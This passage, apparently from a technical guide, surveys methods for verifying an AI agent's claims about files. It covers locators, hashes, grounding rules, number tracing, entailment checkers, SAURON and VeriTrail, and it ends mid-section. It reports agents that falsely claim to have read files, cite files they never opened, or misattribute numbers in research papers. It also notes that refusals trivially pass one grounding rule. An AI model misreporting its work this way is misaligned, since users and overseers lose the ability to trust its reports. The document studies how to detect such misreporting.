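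Whether splitting helps also depends on the evidence that goes with each part. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) studied rumours about breaking news, for which annotators had marked the evidence for each part of a claim. F1 here measures a model's true-or-false verdicts, not the files it retrieved. When the model received each part with its own evidence and the correct verdict on that part, F1 rose from 56.4 to 62.7. On a second dataset, the model received the full block of evidence after every part and no verdicts, and F1 fell from 75.5 to 68.8.

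In practice, a model also has to supply the verdicts on the parts, and it makes mistakes. When Akhter and colleagues used a model's verdicts on the rumours, F1 was about 60 with matched evidence and 43 with repeated evidence. This is a good reason to give every claim its own locator, although people supplied the matched evidence in this experiment and an agent would have to find it.

How finely an answer should be split also depends on the verifier. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), training a splitter to suit a particular verifier has raised F1 by up to 6.24 points. For questions about files, a reasonable rule is to split wherever two parts could need different locators, as the deposit and the end date do.

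### Locators and what breaks them

A locator should lead the software and the user to the same place. Its form depends on the type of file.

| File | Locator, in addition to the path | Change that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Line numbers | Someone inserts a line above the passage |
| Spreadsheet | Sheet, column header and row label | Someone renames the header or label |
| PDF | Page, and a rectangle on the page | A new version has different page breaks |
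| Image | A rectangle in pixels | Someone crops, rotates or resizes the image |
| Audio or video | Start and end times | Someone trims the beginning |

A reference to a value by name usually stays correct longer than one by position. If someone sorts a spreadsheet, cell B7 may hold a different value, but the column "Deposit" and the row "Flat 2" still lead to the right one. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) use names this way in *Beyond fabrication* to trace numbers to result files. For a CSV table, they record the column header and the first fields of the row. For JSON, which stores data under nested labels, they record the chain of labels leading to the value. For log files, which have no such labels, they record the text of the line.

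Page numbers need some care, because the page printed as 3 may be the fifth page of the PDF. The words from scans, photos and recordings come from text recognition or transcription, which can be wrong, so a quotation that matches a transcript may not match the recording. The locator should therefore keep the rectangle in the image or the times in the recording as well as the words, so that the user can check the original.

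If the tenant moves lease.pdf to another folder, the path stops working although the evidence is intact. Editing the file is more dangerous, because the path still works but the passage may have changed. Software can distinguish the two cases with a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do. If the same hash turns up under a new path, the file has moved. If the path is the same but the hash is different, someone has changed the file, and the software needs to check the claim again.

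A hash doesn't show what changed, and saving a PDF again can change its hash without changing its text. Storing the quotation too, with a few words from either side, lets the software search the new version for it and update the position if it finds exactly one match. The software should also compute the hash when the agent reads the file, since the file may change before the agent finishes its answer.

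Version identifiers, such as commit names in the version-control system Git, also let the user retrieve the old contents, which a hash can't do. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) fixed each of the 16 code repositories in its experiment to a particular version, such as release 3.1.0 of Flask. Otherwise, a function could have moved to another file and made a correct answer look wrong. Most personal folders have no version history, so a hash and a saved copy of the passage are the practical choice there.

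### Checks that need no judgement of meaning

With the claims and locators in place, software can run four simple checks.

- **The path exists.** This catches invented file names, such as the health journal in HippoCamp.
- **The agent opened the file.** The evidence for this is a tool call in the trace, since agents sometimes falsely report having read a file. The check should also confirm that the returned text includes the cited passage, because some tools return only the start of a long file.
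- **The quotation matches.** A text search can ignore line breaks and the style of quotation marks, but it must not ignore a digit or the word "not".
- **The number appears.** The software has to treat "$1,800" and "1800.00" as equal, and allow for rounding.

Elkoussy and Perez turned the second check into a formal rule. AgentLTL is a language for writing rules that software can test against a trace, and its grounding rule is:

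for every name e in the answer, e is among the names in the tool results

The software matches text patterns to extract names from the answer, such as file paths, functions and other code identifiers. The implementation accepts only names from files that the agent read, although the rule as stated would accept a path from any tool result. A path that the agent saw only in a directory listing doesn't count, because a listing shows that a file exists but not what it contains.

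In one run, Elkoussy and Perez asked an agent where the plotting library matplotlib defines the function print_progress. The agent listed three folders and answered with lib/matplotlib/\_\_init\_\_.py, a plausible file that it had never opened. The function was in a different folder. The path was real, so the answer would have passed the first check, but it failed the grounding rule.

Elkoussy and Perez collected 1,917 traces from three models answering questions of this kind. At most 4.1% of answers were both correct and grounded for any combination of model and prompt. The largest model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered 49.7% of questions correctly under the default prompt, but none of its answers passed the rule. They suggest that the models were recalling the code from training.

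The paper's detailed results make this explanation doubtful. Models should remember popular code best, but correct answers that failed the rule were most common for the least popular repositories (51.3% of answers, compared with 22.9% for the most popular). The paper's main text describes this trend backwards. Popular repositories are also larger, which makes them harder to search, so the comparison doesn't rule out recall. But the rule probably explains some of the failures, because a single unseen name fails the whole answer. In one run, a long answer failed even though the agent had seen 53 of its 76 names.

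The rule also passes some answers too easily. A refusal contains no names, so it always passes. When a stricter prompt told the models to state only what they had read or else decline, 91.7% of Qwen3.5-397B's grounded answers were refusals. An agent can also open the wrong file, name it in its answer, and pass.

Elkoussy and Perez compared the rule with a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, acting as a judge. In one version, the judge saw the trace and decided whether it supported every claim in the answer. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers, while the rule accepted 20.9%. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but mostly because both rejected so many. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.09. The published rates imply that about six in ten of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule, which contradicts Elkoussy and Perez's conclusion that the judge treats passing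 the rule as necessary but not sufficient.

In the other version, the judge received only the question and the answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. It agreed with the answer key 62.8% of the time under the default prompt and 67.4% under the stricter one. Without the trace, a judge can assess whether a path is plausible but not whether the agent opened the file.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

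The fourth check, that a number appears in the files, is weaker than it seems. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tested it on papers from a benchmark in which nine AI research agents each tackled 15 open research problems and submitted a paper with all their working files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand. Of these, 211 were reported results (the others were mostly settings), and 53 of the results lacked support. Only 6 of the 53 had no source in the files, while the other 47 were in the files but belonged to something else.

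Some papers reported a standard deviation as a mean, or credited the proposed method with a baseline score. One paper reported an overhead multiplier of 1.57, but the only matching number in the files was a running time of 1.57 seconds. After adjusting for how they sampled the numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed in this way. A check for whether each number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported ones.

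They built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It extracts each number from the paper along with the surrounding words, or the row label, column header and caption if the number is in a table. It then searches the result files for values that round to the same number. The paper, the agent's notes and its code don't count as evidence. An early version indexed a text copy of the paper, so the paper's numbers could have been checked against the paper itself. The same could happen in a personal folder if an agent saves a summary there and later cites it.

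For each match, the checker scores how well the words around the number fit the words in the locator:

score = shared words ÷ √(words in either × words around the number)

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten decoys, made by slightly shifting the number's last digits. At the strict setting, it certifies a number only if the number's score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

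One paper reported an entropy of 0.8749 bits. The best match was 0.87487 under the label half_chain_entropy_bits, and the checker certified it. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match, a configuration setting, scored 0.11, so the checker didn't certify the result.

Of the 85 labelled numbers that the checker certified, 78 were traceable to the right result. Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on all 135 submissions in the benchmark. It produced results for 99 of them, which contained 14,577 numbers. Most of the other 36 were too large to process.

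| Agent | Submissions checked | Numbers certified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| astra-6 (OpenAI) | 4 | 76 |
| sol-5.6 (OpenAI) | 7 | 63 |
| Seven other agents | 88 | 8 to 17 |

These percentages are best read as lower bounds on the share of numbers with a proper source. In the labelled samples, the checker certified only a little over a third of the traceable numbers, and most of the numbers it didn't certify were traceable. It often missed numbers in sentences that report several results, because the extra words lower the score. It also can't trace a number that the agent calculated while writing and never saved. For opus-5.5, an Anthropic model, the checker certified 14% of numbers, but 99% of the agent's numbers appeared somewhere in its files.

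The gap between agents is probably real. Among traceable numbers in the labelled sample, the checker certified 50% for sol-5.6 and 49% for the other agents combined, so it doesn't seem to favour sol-5.6's way of keeping files. The 76% for astra-6 is less certain because it is based on 113 numbers in four papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave the labelled numbers to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, along with the best matches from the files. The model accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with 7 for the checker. Among the numbers not used for tuning, the two methods agreed in accepting 52, of which 51 were traceable. Using the checker first and a model for what remains would therefore settle more claims than either could safely settle alone.

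### The claim table for the lease draft

The table below applies the four checks to the tenant's draft. It assumes that the agent opened both files and received the passages it cites.

| Claim | Locator | Quotation | Path exists | Agent opened it | Quotation matches | Figure appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant's current lease requires a deposit of $1,800 | lease.pdf, page 3 | "Tenant pays a deposit of $1,800" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
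| The tenant's current lease ends on 31 August 2027 | renewal.pdf, page 1 | "The term now ends on 31 August 2027" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both claims pass every check, although the deposit is wrong. The stricter checker wouldn't catch the error either. It ignores whole numbers, but its method can be applied by hand. The first claim has five significant words (tenant, current, lease, requires, deposit), and so do the file name and quotation (lease, pdf, tenant, pays, deposit). They share three words out of seven, so the score is 3 ÷ √(7 × 5), or about 0.51, well above 0.12. No decoy such as 1,798 or 1,802 appears in the folder, so the method would certify the number.

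The method would catch some other errors, such as a draft that gave $2,400, the figure from the listing for another flat. That number also appears in the folder, but fewer of the surrounding words would match. The $1,800 is harder to catch because it is a deposit in a lease for the right flat. The mistake is in the word "current", and finding it requires checking the meaning.

The correct answer does worse than the draft on the fourth check because no file contains the figure $2,000. A claim table therefore needs a separate row type for calculated values, with a locator for each input ($1,800 in lease.pdf and $200 in renewal.pdf) and the calculation. Software can then check both inputs and redo the sum.

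## Judging whether the cited passage supports the claim

An AI agent's investment report stated that the UK competition regulator closed an investigation into Amazon in February 2024, and cited the government's page on the case. The page gives the closing date as 3 November. Because the page exists and covers the right case, someone has to read it and compare the dates to notice the mistake. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) documents this error and found that 10% to 20% of claims in such investment reports couldn't be verified from their citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) also found that research reports from 14 language models consistently cited working, relevant pages but did worst on factual accuracy.

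A support check automates this comparison. It takes one claim and the content at its locator, and returns one of three verdicts:

- Supported: the content establishes the whole claim.
- Unsupported: the content contradicts the claim or fails to establish part of it.
- Undecidable: the check can't reach a verdict, for instance because a scan is illegible or the claim has two possible meanings.

In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), about 5% of tasks failed because the judging model reached its output limit before it settled on a verdict. The study counts these as errors, but a final check could treat them as undecidable and run them again.

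### What counts as support

A passage supports a claim if it entails the claim, meaning anyone who accepts the passage must also accept the claim. "Tenant pays a deposit of $1,800" entails that the deposit is more than $1,000. It doesn't entail that the landlord will return the deposit, even if landlords usually do. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) follows the usual convention of counting a claim as unsupported if the document doesn't entail it, even if it's true.

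LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* presents the main public benchmark for this task. Each item has a document, a claim, and a human label for whether the document supports the claim. This yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a document that contradicts the claim from one that never mentions it. A final check should distinguish the two, because a document that contradicts the claim often contains the right answer, but if the document doesn't mention the claim, the agent has to look elsewhere. *LLMpedia* (2026) explicitly instructs its judging model never to treat a missing mention as refutation, because a naive judge otherwise confuses the two and marks too many claims as false.

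For claims with several parts, the instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) let a judge return "supported" only if the passages establish the whole claim, but one contradicted part is enough to refute it.

### Small checkers and large ones

The checkers that need the least compute are small models trained to recognise entailment. *R2VC* (2026) uses one that takes a claim and a passage and returns the probabilities that the passage contradicts the claim, is neutral towards it, or entails it. The software runs the model on every candidate passage and records the highest entailment and contradiction scores. Developers can instead give a general-purpose language model the passage, the claim and instructions.

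Small models can be nearly as accurate as large ones. On about 3,000 claims from biographies, *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) measured 83.1% accuracy for MiniCheck, a small entailment model, and 84.3% for GPT-4o. In 2026, several companies also released decision models, which pick an answer from a fixed list and attach a probability to it, without writing text.

Do Rosario and Atef, who work at the company CustomGPT.ai, compared a decision model called Jev with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. They used the benchmark's standard score, which gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake:

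balanced accuracy = (share of supported claims accepted + share of unsupported claims rejected) ÷ 2

They calculated this for each of the benchmark's 11 datasets and averaged the results. Guessing would score 50%. Jev scored 73.3% and GPT-6 Astra 73.8%, which is well within the margin of error. Checking 1,000 claims cost about 5 cents with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra. But Jev accepted 23% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14% for GPT-6 Astra. In a final check, accepting an unsupported claim is more harmful than rejecting a supported one, because the user receives a false claim that the software appears to have confirmed.

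The best results on the full benchmark are a little higher. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) tested their own commercial product on all 29,320 claims and got a balanced accuracy of 79.5%, matching the best system on the public leaderboard in mid-November. The product combines three models and counts evidence against a claim only if two of them agree. It accepted 81.9% of supported claims and caught 77.2% of unsupported ones. One of its three models, used alone, accepted 89.1% and caught 66.6%.

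These rates would produce many false alarms in everyday use. Suppose an agent's answers contain 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported. At its average rates, the product would flag about 8 of the 10 unsupported claims and about 16 of the 90 supported ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong.

Hobbs and Hinson's results also suggest that checking small pieces of text helps. News summaries that are mostly right but contain one wrong detail are especially hard to check as a whole. The single model caught 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries, while the full product caught 33, often because it examined them sentence by sentence. Longer sources are also harder to check against. The product scored 81.0% on documents under 200 words and 77.4% on those of 800 words or more, and a forty-page lease is far longer than that.

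### Doubtful labels and disagreeing checkers

Some of a checker's apparent mistakes are labeling errors in the benchmark. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, examined 1,749 examples from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They found 117 wrong labels and 159 examples that reasonable people could label either way. In one ambiguous example, whether the article supports the claim depends on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United.

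Correcting or removing these examples raised the scores of nine models by 8 to 13 points. Part of that increase comes from how examples were selected for review. People reviewed only examples where a language model's answer differed from the original label, so every correction moved a label towards a model's answer.

Checkers also disagree about the same citations. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, ran five checkers on cited answers about scientific literature. The share of citations flagged as unsupported ranged from 3% to 18%, and much of the difference came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. On claims with human labels, the strictest checker caught 97% of the unsupported claims but accepted only 25% of the supported ones. The most lenient caught 54% and accepted 90%.

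Most of these checkers produce a score, so developers can choose how strict to be. Goo and colleagues describe a way to set the threshold for a target catch rate:

1. Collect n citations that people have labelled unsupported, and have the checker score each one for support.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, and take the score in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
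4. Flag every new citation that scores at or below that value.

With 99 labelled citations and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, k is 90. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the rule has at least a 90% chance of catching it.

This guarantee holds only if the new errors resemble the labelled ones. Goo and colleagues set a threshold using unrelated passages from the right paper, which are easy to reject. The threshold caught 90% of these, but only 37% of human-labelled cases where the passage was on topic but didn't support the claim. An agent that has searched a folder for "deposit" will mostly cite passages about deposits, so its errors are likely to be the kind that is harder to catch.

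### Agents that open the source themselves

The checkers above judge whatever text they receive, but an agent can open the documents and search for the evidence itself. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) introduces an agent for checking research reports. The agent reads the whole report to understand the claim in context, searches the web, and summarises the documents it finds. It then asks questions about each document to recover details that the summaries left out. If the evidence is still insufficient, it searches again.

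This agent judged 83.4% of 621 test claims correctly with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. The best of four methods that match claims with short search snippets reached 58.5%. Those methods often rejected true claims because no single snippet established them. The agent cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking related claims in groups of up to ten cut this to $0.21 but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

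The comparison probably favours the agent somewhat. Huang and colleagues had experts label the test's claims, then reconsider their labels after reading the verdicts and evidence of three agents, two of which were versions of the agent being tested. The experts did need help, though, since they were right on 60.8% of hidden claims with known answers when working alone and 90.9% after the last round of review. People checking an agent's claims may therefore do better if the software shows them the evidence behind each verdict.

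### How SAURON checks evidence

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a system that grades a finished agent run by marking each criterion on a list as met or unmet. It combines an agent that looks for evidence with a separate check on everything the agent finds.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to track February spending and update a report on saving for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. One criterion is that the stored savings goal is $20,000. Another is that the report's total for Amazon purchases matches the account data the agent retrieved.

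SAURON works through the criteria as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence, and writes a short guide to the run. The guide can't count as evidence.
2. For each group, an investigator (a language model with search tools) looks through the trace and the final state, which consists of the files and stored values that the agent left behind. Each search returns a limited amount of text.
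3. When the investigator finds something relevant, it proposes an evidence atom, made up of a claim, a type and a locator. One atom has the claim "the stored house-fund goal is $20,000", the type "state value match", and the locator budget.house_fund.goal.
4. A separate verifier fetches the content at the locator. If there is nothing to fetch, it rejects the atom.
5. Ordinary software compares exact values, such as the $20,000. Claims that need interpretation go to another model, which receives only the claim and the fetched content.
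6. The investigator proposes a verdict and cites its verified atoms. SAURON accepts the verdict only if there is at least one such atom and the atoms support it.

For the Amazon criterion, the investigator finds $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. Both figures pass verification but differ, so SAURON marks the criterion unmet and saves a receipt listing the evidence.

The model in step 5 doesn't receive the investigator's reasoning, so a persuasive but mistaken argument from the investigator can't affect its verdict. Its instructions allow paraphrase but "no extrapolation, no assumption about things the source does not show". When the verifier rejects an atom, it gives a reason, and the investigator can revise the claim or look for better evidence. If the investigator runs out of budget, SAURON marks the remaining criteria unmet and notes that evidence is missing.

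### How well SAURON performs

Sanayei and colleagues tested SAURON on 100 runs of a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria in total. Two human annotators graded each criterion and agreed 95% of the time, and a senior annotator settled the disagreements. About 30% of the criteria were unmet. F1 here measures how well a verifier finds the unmet criteria, and a verifier that marked everything unmet would score about 0.46.

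A second test used 637 pairs of runs. In most pairs, the researchers planted a fault, such as a false claim of having done something, in one run but not the other. The table shows the results with GPT-5.6 Sol as the underlying model.

| Verifier | Evidence besides the agent's response | F1 | Cost for 100 runs | Faults detected (%) | False alarms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and trace | 0.96 | $298 | 97 | 2 |
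| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 | 52 | 43 |
| Archipelago | Changes to the state | 0.92 | $2,058 | 58 | 50 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | $76 | 51 | 68 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and trace | 0.52 | $235 | 78 | 42 |

Autorubric judges from the response alone, so it has almost nothing to check when a response plausibly claims that the task is done. It did little better than chance on the planted faults. Of the 2,586 criteria, it passed 131 that were unmet and failed 557 that were met.

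Many planted faults were visible only in the trace, which put Gandalf and Autorubric at a disadvantage. Given the full trace, Gandalf detected 74% of faults with 7% false alarms, and Autorubric detected 84% with 13%. Both still trailed SAURON, mainly because they missed conflicts between what the agent recorded and the actual final state.

SAURON cost about $3 per run, or 12 cents per criterion. That is reasonable for grading a long task, but expensive for checking a question about a lease that was cheap to answer.

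Sanayei and colleagues removed or replaced parts of SAURON one at a time to see which mattered. Removing access to the trace lowered F1 by 0.15. Removing the model that checks interpretive claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cost by a third. Replacing the exact comparisons with model checks made no measurable difference. Most of SAURON's accuracy therefore seems to come from finding the right evidence, and the support check adds a smaller improvement.

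SAURON's labels differed from the human labels on 65 criteria, and in 48 of them it applied the criterion more strictly than the annotators did. For example, one criterion required a billing date of May 22, 2026, and the report gave only "May 22", which the annotators accepted and SAURON rejected. Only three of the 65 disagreements were about what the evidence showed.

SAURON grades finished runs. Sanayei and colleagues didn't test it as a stage that improves an agent's answers, and they leave its use in training to future work. SAURON also uses criteria prepared in advance for each task, while a final check has to extract the claims from the answer. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) describes a different evidence-based verifier that raised an agent's success on three benchmarks when it ran inside the agent's loop.

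### Passages that only seem to support a claim

Some cited passages are about a different subject from the claim. If a checker receives only the line "Deposit: $2,400" from listing.pdf, it can't tell that the line is about another flat. Before a passage can count for or against a claim, the software in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) compares details such as the company, the reporting period, the units and the version of the source. A mismatch means only that the passage can't settle whether the claim is true. A quarterly profit, for example, can't refute a claim about the full year. For a lease, the software could compare the address, the parties and the date of the agreement.

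A claim can also drop a qualifier. In an example from *SemanticCite* (2025), a source says exercise reduces the risk of heart disease "by up to 50% in some studies", but it is cited for the claim that exercise guarantees a 50% reduction. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) sorts such overstatements in medical answers into three groups: turning "may consider" into "should", extending a finding from a subgroup to everyone, and turning an association into a cause. *SciLens* (2026), a system for checking scientific claims, treats "all", "only" and "highest" strictly, because one counterexample makes the claim false, but it judges words such as "usually" by the overall trend.

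Other claims need two passages. Neither lease.pdf nor renewal.pdf alone entails the correct deposit of $2,000, so a checker that scores them separately would reject the right answer. The checker has to receive both passages together. Seo and colleagues found that MiniCheck, a small model, fell well behind the best large model on claims that require combining facts, although extra training on synthetic examples of such claims helped a small model considerably.

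The opposite mistake is to accept the claim when one of the two passages is missing. *InteGround* (2025) tests for this by giving checkers incomplete sets of evidence as well as complete ones. A developer could do the same with the lease by removing renewal.pdf and seeing whether the checker still accepts $2,000.

A checker can also share the agent's misreading of a scan or recording. If text recognition turns the renewal's $200 into $700, the agent answers $2,500, and a checker that receives the same recognised text will accept that answer. To catch the error, the checker needs the image itself, and preferably a different model to read it. It also shouldn't rely on text that only accompanies the image. *SciLens* doesn't accept a claim about a figure or table if only the caption supports it.

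Finally, the checker may not see all the relevant text. SAURON gives its checking model at most 12,000 characters and cuts the middle out of anything longer, so if a locator covers a whole lease, the deposit clause could be missing. Goo and colleagues warn that checking only the first part of each passage inflates the count of unsupported citations several times over.

Missing context can also make a false claim look supported. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) tested this by changing the wording of a tool's results while keeping the agent's false answer the same. The checkers accepted the false answer in 30 out of 30 trials when the wording obscured whether the results were complete, and never when the wording was clear. The acceptance rates were the same when the wording obscured a result's scope or uncertainty instead. A file search that stops after 30 matches without reporting the cutoff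 could mislead a checker in the same way, by making it seem that no other file mentions the deposit.

### Checking the $1,800 deposit

The tenant's draft cites a line in lease.pdf that sets the deposit at $1,800. The claim that the deposit is $1,800 therefore passes the support check as long as it leaves out the word "current", even though the renewal raised the deposit.

If the claim refers to "the current lease", the verdict depends on how strict the checker is. A lenient checker assumes the cited lease is current and accepts the claim. A strict one can reject it because the cited line doesn't show that the deposit is still the same. But the strict checker would also reject a correct claim about a tenant who never signed a renewal, since a lease can't show that nobody changed it later.

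SAURON's procedure could also miss the error. An atom stating that lease.pdf sets a deposit of $1,800 is accurate, so the verifier would accept it. The investigator might later find renewal.pdf, but verifying the first atom doesn't require that search. A checker given both passages has enough information to reject the draft's figure, so the software has to find the renewal before it runs the check.

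## Tracing where a claim came from

A support check accepts the end date of 31 August 2027 whether the agent read it in renewal.pdf or guessed it from the usual length of a renewal and cited the file afterwards. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative attribution, which finds a source that supports an output, from contributive attribution, which finds a source that influenced it. They apply contributive attribution mainly to training data, but the files an agent reads can influence its output too. They also note that checking a model's facts against outside sources does little to explain why the model got one wrong, which makes the cause hard to fix.

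### Errors in summaries of summaries

An agent with more files than fit in its context may summarise each file, summarise the summaries, and answer from the result. An error at any step becomes part of the input to the next, where it can change form.

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured this with a chain of four agents. A researcher agent extracted figures from company filings, an analyst calculated changes and ratios, a writer turned them into a report, and a reviewer checked the report for consistency. Each agent received only the previous agent's text. After the researcher's step, Singh and Pawar planted 346 false figures, shifting dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. Their example changes Boeing's cost of goods sold from $63.1 billion to $71.2 billion. The analyst calculates a growth rate from the false figure, and the writer attributes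 the growth to supply-chain problems.

GPT-4o, working without the filings, flagged 72.0% of the false figures in the researcher's output but only 50.9% in the final report. Software that compared numbers with the correct ones caught 91.9% in the researcher's output and 67.1% in the final report. A checker can look up a false figure directly, but it has to find the inputs and redo the calculation to catch a growth rate based on that figure.

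Singh and Pawar also tested where to put the checks. With a check at every handoff, 16.2% of the false figures remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% with a single check at the end and 60.7% with no check. The comparison is unfair to the final check, which could only flag errors, while the handoff checks passed corrections to the next agent. A final check that can correct the answer might do much better, especially if it can read the intermediate texts as well as the files.

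### How VeriTrail follows a claim back

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes a method from Microsoft Research that uses the intermediate texts in this way. For a supported claim, the method returns its provenance, a path from the source files through the intermediate texts to the answer. For an unsupported claim, it tries to identify the step where the error probably entered (error localisation).

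VeriTrail needs a record of the whole process as a directed graph. Each node is a passage from a source file, an intermediate summary, or the final answer. An arrow from one node to another means that the first was an input to the step that produced the second. Each node also has a stage number, which is 1 for source passages and highest for the final answer.

After extracting the claims with Claimify, VeriTrail checks each one as follows:

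1. Software collects the texts that went directly into the answer, splits them into sentences, and gives every sentence an identifier.
2. A language model returns the identifiers of sentences that strongly imply that the claim, or part of it, is true or false. It also writes a summary of them. The software discards any identifier that it didn't assign.
3. The model gives an interim verdict: fully supported, not fully supported, or inconclusive. If it selected no sentences, the verdict is automatically "not fully supported".
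4. The software goes back one step. After a "fully supported" or "inconclusive" verdict, it collects only the inputs of the texts that supplied evidence. After "not fully supported", it collects the inputs of every text it has just checked, in case the model overlooked something.
5. The process repeats until it runs out of new texts to check or the model has returned "not fully supported" q times in a row. The user chooses q.

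Because the model selects sentences by identifier, it can't put an invented quotation into the evidence, but it can still select an irrelevant sentence or miss an important one. The summaries have no such safeguard against invented content. The model bases its verdict on the summary for intermediate texts, but it receives the full passage for source files.

To locate an error, VeriTrail finds the last round that ended in "fully supported" before the final negative verdict. The intermediate texts that supplied evidence in that round contain the claim, but their inputs don't support it, so the model probably introduced the error when it wrote them. If the model returned "not fully supported" in every round until the limit q, VeriTrail places the error in the final answer. If some verdicts were inconclusive and none was positive, VeriTrail can't identify the stage where the error occurred.

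### A three-level example

Suppose the tenant's agent first summarises the two agreements and then answers from the summaries alone.

| Stage | Text | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | lease.pdf | The deposit is $1,800 |
| 1 | renewal.pdf | The deposit rises by $200, and the term now ends on 31 August 2027 |
| 2 | Summary A, from lease.pdf | The original deposit is $1,800 |
| 2 | Summary B, from renewal.pdf | The deposit stays at $1,800, and the lease now ends on 31 August 2027 |
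| 3 | Answer | The current lease requires a deposit of $1,800 and ends on 31 August 2027 |

For the deposit claim, VeriTrail checks both summaries in round 1, finds evidence in each, and returns "fully supported". In round 2 it checks both files, finds the $200 increase, and returns "not fully supported". The evidence in the last round that returned "fully supported" came from stage 2, so VeriTrail correctly places the error there, but it doesn't show which of the two summaries is wrong.

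Only Summary B supplies evidence for the end date in round 1, so VeriTrail opens only renewal.pdf in round 2. The verdict is "fully supported" in both rounds. The evidence trail has one sentence from the summary and one from the file, so the tenant can read it in a few seconds.

Omissions are harder to catch. If Summary B left out the deposit, the evidence for $1,800 in round 1 would probably come from Summary A alone. VeriTrail would then open only lease.pdf, find the same figure, and accept the claim without reading the renewal. It would avoid this mistake only if the model also selected Summary B's sentence about the extension, because that sentence helps show which lease is current.

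In an example from Microsoft's *VeriTrail* article, an error entered at the last step. The answer included the claim that the difficulty of repairing electric-car batteries contributes to slow car sales in China. The closest evidence in the answer's direct inputs was a statement that such problems "may also contribute" to slow sales, which didn't mention China. An earlier text linked battery problems to China's electric-car market but not to slow sales. With q set to 2, VeriTrail stopped after two negative verdicts and traced the error to the final answer.

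### What q changes

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on two datasets. FABLES+ has 734 claims from summaries of 22 books. A model wrote these by summarising short chunks of each book, then repeatedly summarising groups of summaries. DiverseSumm+ has 560 claims from answers to 20 questions about 1,479 news articles. To produce the answers, a system called GraphRAG extracted people, things and relationships from the articles, wrote reports on groups of them, and combined partial answers. Its graphs contained about 114,000 texts per question.

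The table shows the results with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The retrieval baseline gave the same model the 15 source passages most similar to each claim. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a method can't score well by accepting every claim.

| Method | Dataset | Macro F1 | Unsupported claims caught (%) | Flags that were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
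| VeriTrail, q = 1 | Books | 74.0 | 86.5 | 44.1 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | Books | 84.5 | 70.8 | 75.6 |
| Retrieval baseline | Books | 69.6 | 69.8 | 39.6 |
| VeriTrail, q = 1 | News | 76.6 | 89.8 | 55.1 |
| VeriTrail, q = 3 | News | 79.5 | 55.9 | 84.5 |
| Retrieval baseline | News | 75.1 | 57.5 | 66.4 |

With q = 1, one negative verdict is enough to flag a claim, so VeriTrail catches most unsupported claims but also flags many supported ones. With q = 3, it keeps searching after a negative verdict and often finds support it had missed. Fewer of its flags are wrong, but it misses more unsupported claims. On the news articles, VeriTrail with q = 3 caught slightly fewer unsupported claims than the baseline did.

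The better setting of q depends on how the errors are weighed. Macro F1 is higher at q = 3 on both datasets. Balanced accuracy is higher at q = 1, by 84.6% to 83.6% on the books and 83.0% to 76.3% on the news. Using q = 1 makes sense if a person will review each flag, and q = 3 is safer if software will delete flagged claims.

The choice of q also affects whether VeriTrail flags a claim that is supported by the source files but not by the texts the agent worked from. Suppose the agent guesses a date that is in renewal.pdf but in neither summary. With q = 1, VeriTrail flags the date after checking the summaries, but with a higher q, it goes on to check the file and accepts the date. The human labels in both datasets record only whether the sources support a claim, so the flag would count as a false alarm, even though it correctly shows that the agent didn't get the date from those texts.

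Tracing is expensive. With q = 3, VeriTrail cost $1.20 per claim on the books and $2.12 on the news, compared with $0.12 and $0.04 for the baseline. Human annotation cost $1.65 and $2.41. With q = 1 and a cheaper model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, VeriTrail's cost fell to $0.09 and $0.14, and it still did better than the baseline.

### How far to trust the error stage

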